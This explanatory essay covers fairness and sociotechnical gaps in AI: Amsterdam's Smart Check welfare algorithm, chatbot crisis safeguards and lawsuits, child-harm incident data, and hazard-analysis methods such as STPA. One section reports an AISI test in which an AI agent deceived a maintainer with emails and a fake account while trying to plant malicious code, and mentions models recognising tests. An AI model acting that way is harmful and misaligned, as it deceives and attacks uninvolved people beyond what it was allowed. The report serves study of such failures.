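But even when a combination is possible in theory, it may be impossible to train a model that achieves it. Bell and colleagues also tested their idea on five real datasets by looking for selections of people that met all the limits. They used the known outcomes, which a developer would have to predict, and still found no suitable selection for some tasks, including one about exam results in which the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

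The theorem also assumes that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to a system and its stakes. Base rates can then become equal and the measures compatible, although sometimes only if the system attaches different stakes to different groups, such as smaller penalties for one nationality, which few cities could defend. Helping people fill in the form correctly would be a less objectionable way to change a base rate, if the groups differ because of honest mistakes.

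### Norms to discover and norms to settle

A city can use mathematics to work out which combinations of measures are possible, but not which one it should choose. The formalism trap is to think that mathematics can settle that choice too. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes a similar point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. The methods can show how many more men than women a hiring model selects, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference or how it affects the women.

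Research can resolve what Dobbe and colleagues call normative uncertainty. But normative indeterminacy, the lack of any agreed standard, requires a decision, which raises the question of who gets to make it.

Some of these decisions are hard in a sense that Dobbe and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Amsterdam's choice of measure may be an example, because sparing innocent people from investigation and making a flag mean the same for everyone are both important but share no common unit of comparison. Chang was writing about one person's choices, and Dobbe and colleagues extend her idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes such choices political.

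They want developers to discuss these choices openly with the people affected at every stage, from defining the problem to running the finished system. They value dissent because it can show that a specification needs to be changed or rejected. They say that not building the system should remain an option if people still disagree after discussion.

Researchers in value alignment, who try to build AI systems that act on human values, have a different answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for such systems. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. On this view, people who disagreed over Smart Check still had preferences about investigations, errors and privacy that could be learned, and the city knew too little about them. In principle, a machine could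 also learn a preference not to have the system at all.

Dobbe and colleagues object that human behaviour can be hard to observe, and that observing it closely may require surveillance or enable manipulation. For example, someone who applies for welfare benefits needs the money, so her application doesn't show that she accepts the screening.

### What the welfare recipients objected to

Both views explain part of what happened in Amsterdam. In autumn 2021, city employees presented their plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer features and drop age. The city did not know what people wanted, so it asked them and changed the design, much as the alignment view recommends. The ban on discrimination, however, was an existing norm, and the city tested whether the model complied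 with it.

But the council mainly objected to the project itself. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because there was so little fraud. The city went ahead anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told the Pulitzer Center that everyone had opposed the plan.

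The city already knew what the council wanted, but it had no agreed way to weigh the objections of people under investigation against the interests of other residents, who pay for benefits and may want more checks. More information about preferences would not have settled this. People could also disagree about any rule that a defender of preference learning proposed for combining everyone's preferences.

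Surveys suggest that the answers depend a great deal on who is asked. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports a study of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision on benefits (for example, eight weeks) and getting a faster decision from an AI system that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients opposed the AI system more than non-recipients did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right of appeal made little difference.

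The study partly supports the alignment view, because it shows that researchers can measure these preferences by asking people. But it also shows that a system trained on average opinion would misrepresent the people with the most at stake. The choices were hypothetical, so they may not match what people would do if their own rent depended on a quick decision.

The label "indeterminate" also has a weakness, because it suggests that a norm is missing. The Participation Council believed that the city was violating existing norms, and appealed to fundamental rights and proportionality. Both sides in a dispute can be certain of their own standards without sharing any. Courts sometimes settle such disputes. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts how a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch government system for identifying possible welfare fraud, was unlawful under Article 8 of the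 European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Elected representatives could also have decided whether to use Smart Check, but Amsterdam's city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was being informed rather than asked to vote.

### Better methods, narrower use or no use

Some of the people involved wanted to keep improving the system. De Koning would have liked another 12 months of testing. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks any solution will take trial and error, and asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including government bodies and campaign groups, have written a non-binding joint guideline on applying fairness methods to profiling algorithms.

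Weerts, who worked on the guideline, believes careful development could succeed in some cases. But she points out that a city also has to pay for maintaining the algorithm and for all the experts it needs, and that preventing fraud in the first place might be a better use of the money.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks algorithms for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, including that the system ignores protected characteristics such as gender. This condition is not enough to prevent bias, since Smart Check used neither gender nor nationality and was still biased on both. Removing every trace of these characteristics from the other features would not solve the problem either, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership, both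 overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction.

Amnesty International, some welfare recipients and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, think the public sector should not use AI for such decisions at all. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city who had supported Smart Check, has also given up on using AI to evaluate applicants.

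Ending Smart Check also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers going back a decision too, though people don't see it as one. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates, and says her group has always said so. But the caseworkers' bias is a reason to use an algorithm only if the algorithm is better, and Smart Check was not better in the pilot.

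### Harm from a system that works as intended

De Zwart's criticism would apply even if the pilot had succeeded, with more accurate predictions and equal error rates. He told the Pulitzer Center that the city had used every tool of responsible AI and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do, because nobody can really predict it.

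Equality between groups is not enough. Amsterdam's fairness measure compares groups but does not count how many people in total are investigated needlessly. The city could have achieved perfect equality on this measure by wrongly flagging another 40 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, which would have helped nobody. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home. If those visits count as flags, every group had the same chance of being flagged and the same false positive rate, 100%.

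An accurate system can also harm people. *Applied and Filtered* mentions an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, using facts that included gender and care obligations. If employers are slower to hire mothers, a low score for a mother may be a correct prediction. If the agency then gives less help to people with low scores, she is disadvantaged by both employers and the agency. The agency's use of the prediction would harm her even though the model made no error.

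Unlike the insurer that sets out to reject valid claims, Amsterdam wanted to spare people investigations, but it accepted in advance that some innocent applicants would be investigated. In requirements engineering terms, the system could meet its specification, S, and the city's requirement, R, while people under investigation rejected R.

One objection is that this criticism applies to any check on benefits. Every check will trouble some innocent people, whether a model or a caseworker selects them, and a city that never checks will pay some people who are not entitled. Amsterdam's spokesperson pointed out that national law also obliges Dutch municipalities to punish certain mistakes. If investigations themselves are the problem, the remedy is to change the law or investigate less, and banning an algorithm would do neither.

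That is a fair reply to anyone who blames only the software, but a weaker one to the Participation Council, whose members complained about both the tool and the distrust behind the investigations. An algorithm can also make such a policy harder to challenge. Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients, worries that officials will "hide themselves behind digital walls".

De Zwart, who doesn't oppose every use of algorithms in welfare, asked why Amsterdam doesn't build one to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. Its mistakes would do less harm to the people it flagged, since a wrong flag might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. The system would still need personal data, and it would miss some people in need, perhaps more in one group than another, so the city would again have to choose a measure of fairness.

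## General-purpose AI without a fixed use

A general-purpose model has no settled purpose, unlike Smart Check, which people could argue about because they all knew what it was for. Its developer releases it as a chatbot or rents it to other companies, and people find uses for it afterwards. One person may use it to draft a contract, while another may talk to it at night because nobody else is awake. In requirements engineering terms, the developer has built a system with certain behaviour (S) before anyone has decided where it will be used (W) or what it must achieve (R).

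A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so there is no single gap to look for at release. A gap appears when a person or company gives the model a job it doesn't suit, though it may suit many others. The setting should include any use the developer can foresee, even if nobody planned it, because counting only written requirements would excuse any developer who promises nothing. People disagree about how much this rule requires of developers, especially when users turn to a chatbot for company or in a personal crisis.

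### Chatbots in a crisis

OpenAI's statement *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) said that people were using ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support. The company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and direct people towards help. But it had learned that these safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also said that it had originally specified one ideal behaviour for all users and had added protections for under-18s as ChatGPT grew.

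Both weaknesses depend on the setting. Safeguards that work in ordinary short exchanges may be weakest for someone who has confided in the chatbot for weeks, and an answer that suits a 40-year-old novelist may be wrong for a 13-year-old.

A small share of a chatbot's users can still be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the first estimate still held then, about 1.35 million people a week were having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

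In OpenAI's tests, clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the requirement is not fully settled even among experts.

In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this and related training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In October 2025 it had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. A rate that high cannot rise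 by 50%, so the two tests must have differed.

OpenAI has also changed the product around the model:

- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents about a teenager's use. That month it also announced that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.
- In May 2026 it began offering adults a way to name someone whom the company may alert, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes.
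- In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Most of these changes restore some context that a blank text box leaves out, such as the user's age, last week's conversation or a friend who could call.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personas, made a more drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. A year later the company announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported. In December 2026 Character.AI said a buyer had won its platform at auction and would not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

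Alerting someone outside the conversation raises the base-rate problem again. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Among a million users, 1,500 of whom have such signs, it flags 1,350 of them and 9,985 other people, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. A false flag does little harm if the chatbot only mentions a crisis line, but it matters much more if the company calls the police. At OpenAI, trained reviewers check a case before the company alerts a trusted contact. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

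### Allegations and findings

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, on the day of OpenAI's August statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death. The number of referrals doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI's own account of long conversations is consistent with a chatbot giving good advice many times and then failing.

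Twelve such cases against OpenAI were proceeding together in California by February 2026, and 33 by December. One of the later cases shows how a use can change without anyone deciding to change it. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions, his father told Focal News (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The suit alleges that the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. When he later expressed suicidal thoughts, it allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. He died in April 2026.

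State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, eight more states on 14 October and Texas later that month. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite the sycophancy of some models, a known risk of training on users' approval, as evidence that the company was trying to make people dependent. OpenAI answered that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack and that no system can be perfect.

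These are claims by parties to a dispute, and the courts have decided little. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a 14-year-old's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed in May 2025. The parties settled before the court reached the merits. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers bring such cases, interprets the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether a chatbot is a product as an open question. As of January 2026, the court in the Raine case had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether its design was defective or whether it caused the death.

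In December, a central question in the California cases was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, a classification that would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The label has little bearing on whether there was a gap, since a service can suit its users as badly as a product can.

### A collection of 1,331 incidents

Lawsuits describe the worst cases one at a time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly risked doing so. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest from two other public databases. The incidents involve video recommendations and driverless taxis as well as general-purpose models.

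Two researchers coded each incident independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded one harm to the child, one harm to society and one primary failure, which was the mechanism most directly involved.

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, including its human and organisational context | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of the context (398) |
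| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% | Leaks |

In 2023, for example, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers. The chatbot violated a norm by discussing age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, although the same conversations might have been unremarkable with adults.

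The most common harms to children were to dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to mental health (409). A third of the collection, 447 incidents, involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation. The primary failure was malicious use in only 100 of these, violated norms in 138, and breaches of rules or regulation in 78. Designs that encouraged children to rely on a system or treat it as human were the primary failure in 146 incidents, a third of which involved psychological harm. The researchers classified the Character.AI death as this kind of failure, and they point out that months of conversation can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule.

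An AI system can harm people who have never used it. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. Age checks might have stopped the pupils, but no warning or setting offered to the girls could have helped.

The study supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the systems had passed any benchmark, so the data can't show that they scored as safe before the harm occurred. Classifying each case by its most direct mechanism also favours causes close to the event. The Almendralejo case counts as malicious use, although a tool that blocked requests to undress people in photos would have prevented it. The count for deployment includes human-like design, even though developers can influence how much a model sounds like a friend when they train it.

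The coders often disagreed about failures before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

Reports of harm cannot show how common it is, because nobody knows how many children used these systems without incident. Journalists and courts also notice an arrest or a death more readily than a child who slowly stops seeing friends. The databases rely mainly on English-language reports, and one product can account for many entries. The steep rise in recorded incidents after 2022 may reflect more harm, more use or more reporting.

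### Is safety a property of the model?

If most failures lie outside the model, developers may be putting their effort in the wrong place. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued this before the study appeared. They were writing mainly about misuse, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on what someone does with it. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malice in the web page it links to.
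2. The model doesn't know this context, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. The model can therefore block the harmful use only by refusing the harmless ones as well. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, it would have to refuse to write emails.
4. For most tasks, refusing that much costs too much.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also favour monitoring accounts, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's purpose than a single request does.

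Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the fourth premise has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They first treated intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves, because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think many developers are right to refuse all nudity, since little is lost. So their argument depends on how serious false positives are compared with missed cases, which differs from task to task.

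The argument applies poorly to crisis conversations. A person who confides in a chatbot is usually not hiding the context, and may have described it over several hundred messages. The second premise then fails, and a model that uses what the user has written can respond better without refusing everyone else. Safety summaries work on this principle. Narayanan and Kapoor might not object, because they limit their claim to misuse and say it applies less strongly to other failures.

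The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level. He thought blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful. His view is hard to dispute, but it does not explain how to tell which measure a case needs.

### The attack on a real software project

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a difficult case for the view that safety lies entirely outside the model. In mid-2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents using several models. It reported in August that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against misuse switched off, took the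 other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse the code, and sent the project's maintainer deceptive emails. According to SC Media, the agent had mistakenly concluded that the project would lead it to its target, because the maintainer's email address used a domain it had encountered in the test.

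According to AISI's report, as quoted by Willison, it was at first unclear how far the model had recognised that real people were involved. If the model had thought they were part of the exercise, missing context would explain the attack. AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

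Missing information can't explain those results, because the model had the relevant fact and could judge the act but attacked anyway. The disposition it acquired in training must have contributed. The lower rate among newer models in the same scenario also suggests this. The count of 17 actions out of 19 is weaker evidence, because it depends partly on how many runs each model had.

The setting allowed this disposition to affect a stranger. AISI, the deployer, ran the agents with internet access and, as Anthropic noted in its October assessment, with cyber safeguards off. It also hadn't explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone. According to a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute had not realised that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Cutting the internet connection would have protected the maintainer however badly the model behaved.

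Narayanan and Kapoor explain phishing better, because a well-behaved model can still write the email. Their second premise was stronger when models only answered questions. An agent that plans the deception and sets up the fake accounts has the context, so its training can make a difference. But good training doesn't justify removing the outer defences, because a deployer can't be sure in advance how a model will behave in an untested setting.

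### Whose fault is an unplanned use?

A developer can foresee a use that it didn't design for. OpenAI didn't design ChatGPT as a crisis service, but by early 2023 it was training its models to respond to self-harm, so it had foreseen that some people would use ChatGPT in a crisis. It is less clear when the company learned that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and what it could have done about the problem by then.

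A company can also foresee a kind of use without foreseeing what one person will do. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if a court accepts that argument, a company with 900 million users can be sure that some of them are suicidal or violent, and it can design for such users even though it can't warn every family.

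Foreseeability alone is too broad a test of fault, because with so many users almost everything is foreseeable and the developer would be to blame for almost everything. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists other design choices that product liability law already examines, including warnings, default settings, safeguards and alternative designs. The developer is at fault if a foreseeable use was dangerous and a better design was reasonably available, taking into account its expense and the harm to users whom it would wrongly refuse or report. Later improvements show that a better design was possible, but not that it was available at the time of a particular death.

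A deployer is at fault when it ignores something it knows about the setting that the developer doesn't. Snap, for example, knew that many of its users were teenagers. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detection system mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The developer is responsible for the error, but according to Jiao and colleagues, no person had to confirm the alert before the armed response, and whoever set up the procedure is responsible for that. OpenAI can't divide the blame for ChatGPT this way because it is both developer and deployer.

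Users are to blame when they knowingly use a system to harm someone else, as phishers do. The pupils in Almendralejo bear some blame too, though less than adults would. But it makes little sense to blame a person in crisis for pressing a chatbot until its safeguards fail, because the safeguards are meant to protect that person.

Basing fault on what a developer actually knew would discourage developers from looking for harm. OpenAI published how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent, which makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know of the risk, while a competitor that never counted could still claim that. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same incentive in safety testing, where a company that looks hard for dangerous uses may find one it can't prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. It would be fairer to judge a developer by what it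 would have known if it had looked.

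## Methods for finding gaps before release

Developers and deployers can use several methods to look for harm before release. Most are structured discussions in which people who know different parts of the problem work through set questions about one system. The law sometimes requires a similar impact assessment, but a team can use these methods voluntarily and start while the system is still only an idea.

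### AI Mismatches

Some AI products fail because the task demands better performance than anyone can achieve with the available data. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for teams to notice this problem before they write any code.

The researchers began with 478 reported incidents from two public databases and the research literature, leaving out deliberate misuse, and merged similar ones into 261 cases of harm. They added about 64 widely used applications, such as Siri, and 449 case studies from industry, for a total of 774. Five researchers rated each case by how much expertise the task took and how well the AI had to perform, and noted every factor that might explain a failure. After a year of weekly discussions, they had reduced these factors to seven. They drew each one as a three-by-three matrix with the riskiest squares in red.

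A team uses the three central matrices to judge whether the expected performance is good enough to be useful, whether it will differ between groups in a way that matters, and how much harm the errors would do. The other four help with those judgements by covering the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect, and how hard errors are to detect and fix.

The Required Performance matrix compares the performance a team expects with the minimum the task requires. Facial recognition can fall in a safe square or a red one, depending on its use. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one saved record, which current technology does very well. A police system needs to perform better than the phone because a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest, but it performs worse because it has to pick one person out of many, often from footage with poor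 light and odd angles.

Saxena and colleagues applied the matrices to two child welfare tools from Allegheny County that use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. Under the earlier one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, staff must investigate any report that scores above a certain level unless a supervisor overrides the tool. An error could help break up a family or leave a child in danger, so the researchers judged that the tool needed excellent performance. They expected it to perform less well than that, because the records are patchy and often out of date and caseworkers rely on facts that the records omit.

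The second tool, Hello Baby, identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra support. Families can decline the offer, and those the model misses can still use basic services open to everyone, so moderate performance is enough. Because the two tools make similar predictions from similar data, most of the difference in risk comes from how the county uses them. Testing the models alone would not reveal that difference.

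Saxena and colleagues believe a team could have spotted the problem with the first tool before building it. But they already knew about the criticism of the tool when they placed it in the matrix, and developers with more faith in their data might have placed it elsewhere. Staff also overrode many of its mistaken scores, so the model may not have needed to be excellent by itself.

Expectations about performance can also go out of date quickly. In another example, the researchers wrote that putting *Star Wars* films in the right order required an understanding of time that language models lacked. Leading models can now order the films correctly, so a team has to revisit its matrices when it changes models.

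Most of the same researchers tested a related method on people who had not seen the answers. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 professionals experienced in developing AI products and divided them into four teams. The participants played colleagues at a fictional education company and considered six product ideas. Each person rated an idea on 15 questions about its value, feasibility, cost and possible harm, and then the team placed it on a chart of risk against benefit.

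All four teams put the same two ideas in the worst corner: a system for grading teachers, and one that watches pupils' faces and posture for signs of cheating. This suggests that different teams can reach similar conclusions in a 90-minute session, but it doesn't show that the conclusions were right. The researchers had drawn on a database of known incidents for the risky ideas, which may have made those ideas easy to reject.

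Most participants said they had no say in which new products their employers built. The few who had a say reported that board members or investors often overruled them in favour of more ambitious ideas. A team can therefore find a mismatch and still have to build the product.

### Workshop cards for health and social care

The Oxford-led team that identified eleven challenges of machine learning at work has turned them into a workshop method. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, in *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, designed it for managers, data scientists and care staff who share responsibility for a tool. The method, STCM for short, has four steps:

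1. Participants read eleven cards, one for each challenge. Each card has a definition, an example from health or social care, and questions to discuss about their own tool.
2. They place each card on a chart according to how likely and how severe the problem would be.
3. For a challenge that scores high on both, they sketch eight possible remedies in eight minutes.
4. They compare their ideas with a list of remedies from research and write a plan.

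The researchers tried the method with 26 practitioners in England, 10 from a council's adult social services department and 16 from a group of general practices. Both organisations were already working with a machine learning tool. The council staff discussed all 11 cards in 105 minutes and then planned remedies. The practice staff had less time, discussed three cards and did not reach the planning stage. The study had no control group. The researchers interviewed 11 participants afterwards. Only two were from the practices, and neither was a frontline health worker.

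Participants said the cards had drawn their attention to problems they had not considered, such as poor physical conditions for collecting data. A council data analyst learned that social workers were already swamped with reports. The council's director realised that a wider launch would need much more data sharing than he had assumed. At the practices, staff responsible for introducing the tool were surprised by how little confidence some clinicians had in it. Because those clinicians were already using the tool, this is weak evidence that the workshop can reveal such a problem before release.

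Participants struggled to agree on ratings, partly because some took "severe" to mean bad for the project and others took it to mean bad for the organisation's reputation. One participant from the practices said that discussing challenges without planning remedies "just kind of got everyone riled up and then went away". The version they used lacked the third step, sketching, and they chose remedies only from the list, which several found stifling. Reinmund and colleagues added the sketching step in response but have not yet run a workshop with it.

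Two council staff later reported discussing the remedies in other meetings. The researchers did not follow either organisation long enough to learn whether anyone adopted the remedies or whether they helped.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use a more detailed method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind it in the early 2000s. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she observes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and depend on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete. Older methods mostly trace an accident to a broken part or a human error, while analysts using STPA look for inadequate control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that a loss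 can occur even when every component works properly, as the braking logic did at Warsaw.

Suppose a hospital wants software to warn nurses when a patient on a ward is getting worse. Nurses measure pulse, breathing and blood pressure and type in the readings. A model turns these into a score, and if the score is above a cut-off, the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The nurse examines the patient and, if necessary, calls a doctor.

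The analysts first list the losses, the outcomes that the people concerned consider unacceptable. Examples are the death of a patient who would have survived with earlier treatment, and other patients going without care while nurses answer needless alerts. The analysts then identify hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss, such as a patient deteriorating while nobody who could treat her knows. They also decide which parts of the system the hospital can control, which include staffing and software settings but not the course of the illness.

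The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. Managers set the cut-off and the number of nurses, the software alerts the nurse, and the nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor. Feedback travels in the opposite direction. The diagram shows a weak point, because all the software's information about the patient comes from readings the nurse has to take.

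In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. For each action in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it at the wrong moment, stop it too soon or take it in the wrong circumstances. In the fourth step, they work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The table shows this for the alert.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
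|---|---|
| The software sends no alert although the patient is deteriorating | Nurses trust the software and take readings less often when it is silent |
| The software sends an alert for a stable patient while a sicker one needs the nurse | Managers kept a cut-off that suited another hospital |
| The alert comes too late | Nurses write readings on paper and type them in at the end of the round |
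| The alert stops too soon | It disappears when the nurse opens it, before anyone has examined the patient |

Each cause leads to a safety requirement. To address the first cause, the software could display the age of the last reading and request a new one after a set time. To address the last, the alert could stay open until the nurse records an examination. A test on the hospital's old records would probably miss the first cause, because nurses took those readings before they had any software to rely on.

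*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, notes that STPA is a worst-case method. The analysis can show that nurses might take fewer readings, but the hospital would need a trial to find out whether they do.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands, an automatic insulin controller in Canada, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They found that the four steps worked for all three, with some changes. They counted losses of privacy and creativity as well as injuries. They also let a component's place in the diagram vary, since the sepsis warning only advises doctors unless the hospital makes them follow it, in which case it controls them. Finally, they added a type of scenario in which retraining or new uses change what a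 system can do faster than its safeguards adapt.

In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues identified a hazard in which a doctor misunderstands an alert and misdiagnoses a baby. Someone auditing only the model could find its performance acceptable and miss this hazard. The researchers checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but did not compare STPA with another method or measure whether the analysis prevented any harm. One researcher carried out the three analyses, although the co-authors reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest having several analysts compare their lists.

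The method also takes a lot of work. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and proposes using language models to help with it. Other researchers have extended the method to more kinds of loss. *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers advanced models whose abilities outgrow the safeguards around them.

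There is some evidence from outside AI that STPA finds hazards other methods overlook. In a 2014 review of hazard analysis for nuclear control systems, Teikari reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods missed.

### Participatory design

An analyst can fill in an STPA diagram without meeting a patient, but in participatory design, the people who will use a system or live with its results help to design it. The approach developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers on the computers arriving in their members' workplaces. The Durham miners had earlier done something similar when they devised their own rota.

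Forms of participation differ in how much participants can decide. In a consultation, they comment on someone else's plan. In a co-design workshop, they produce part of the design. They can also share the decision about whether to go ahead. The Situate AI Guidebook, which Reinmund and colleagues describe, contains questions for public agencies to discuss with frontline workers and community advocates before committing to a tool. AI Failure Cards help people affected by AI in homelessness services suggest remedies for its failures.

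*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 project in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had people build the policy that an algorithm would follow. They worked with a service that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of who should get a delivery, and the system combined the models by a vote. Lee and colleagues reported that this made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer. It also revealed inconsistencies in how the service had been making decisions.

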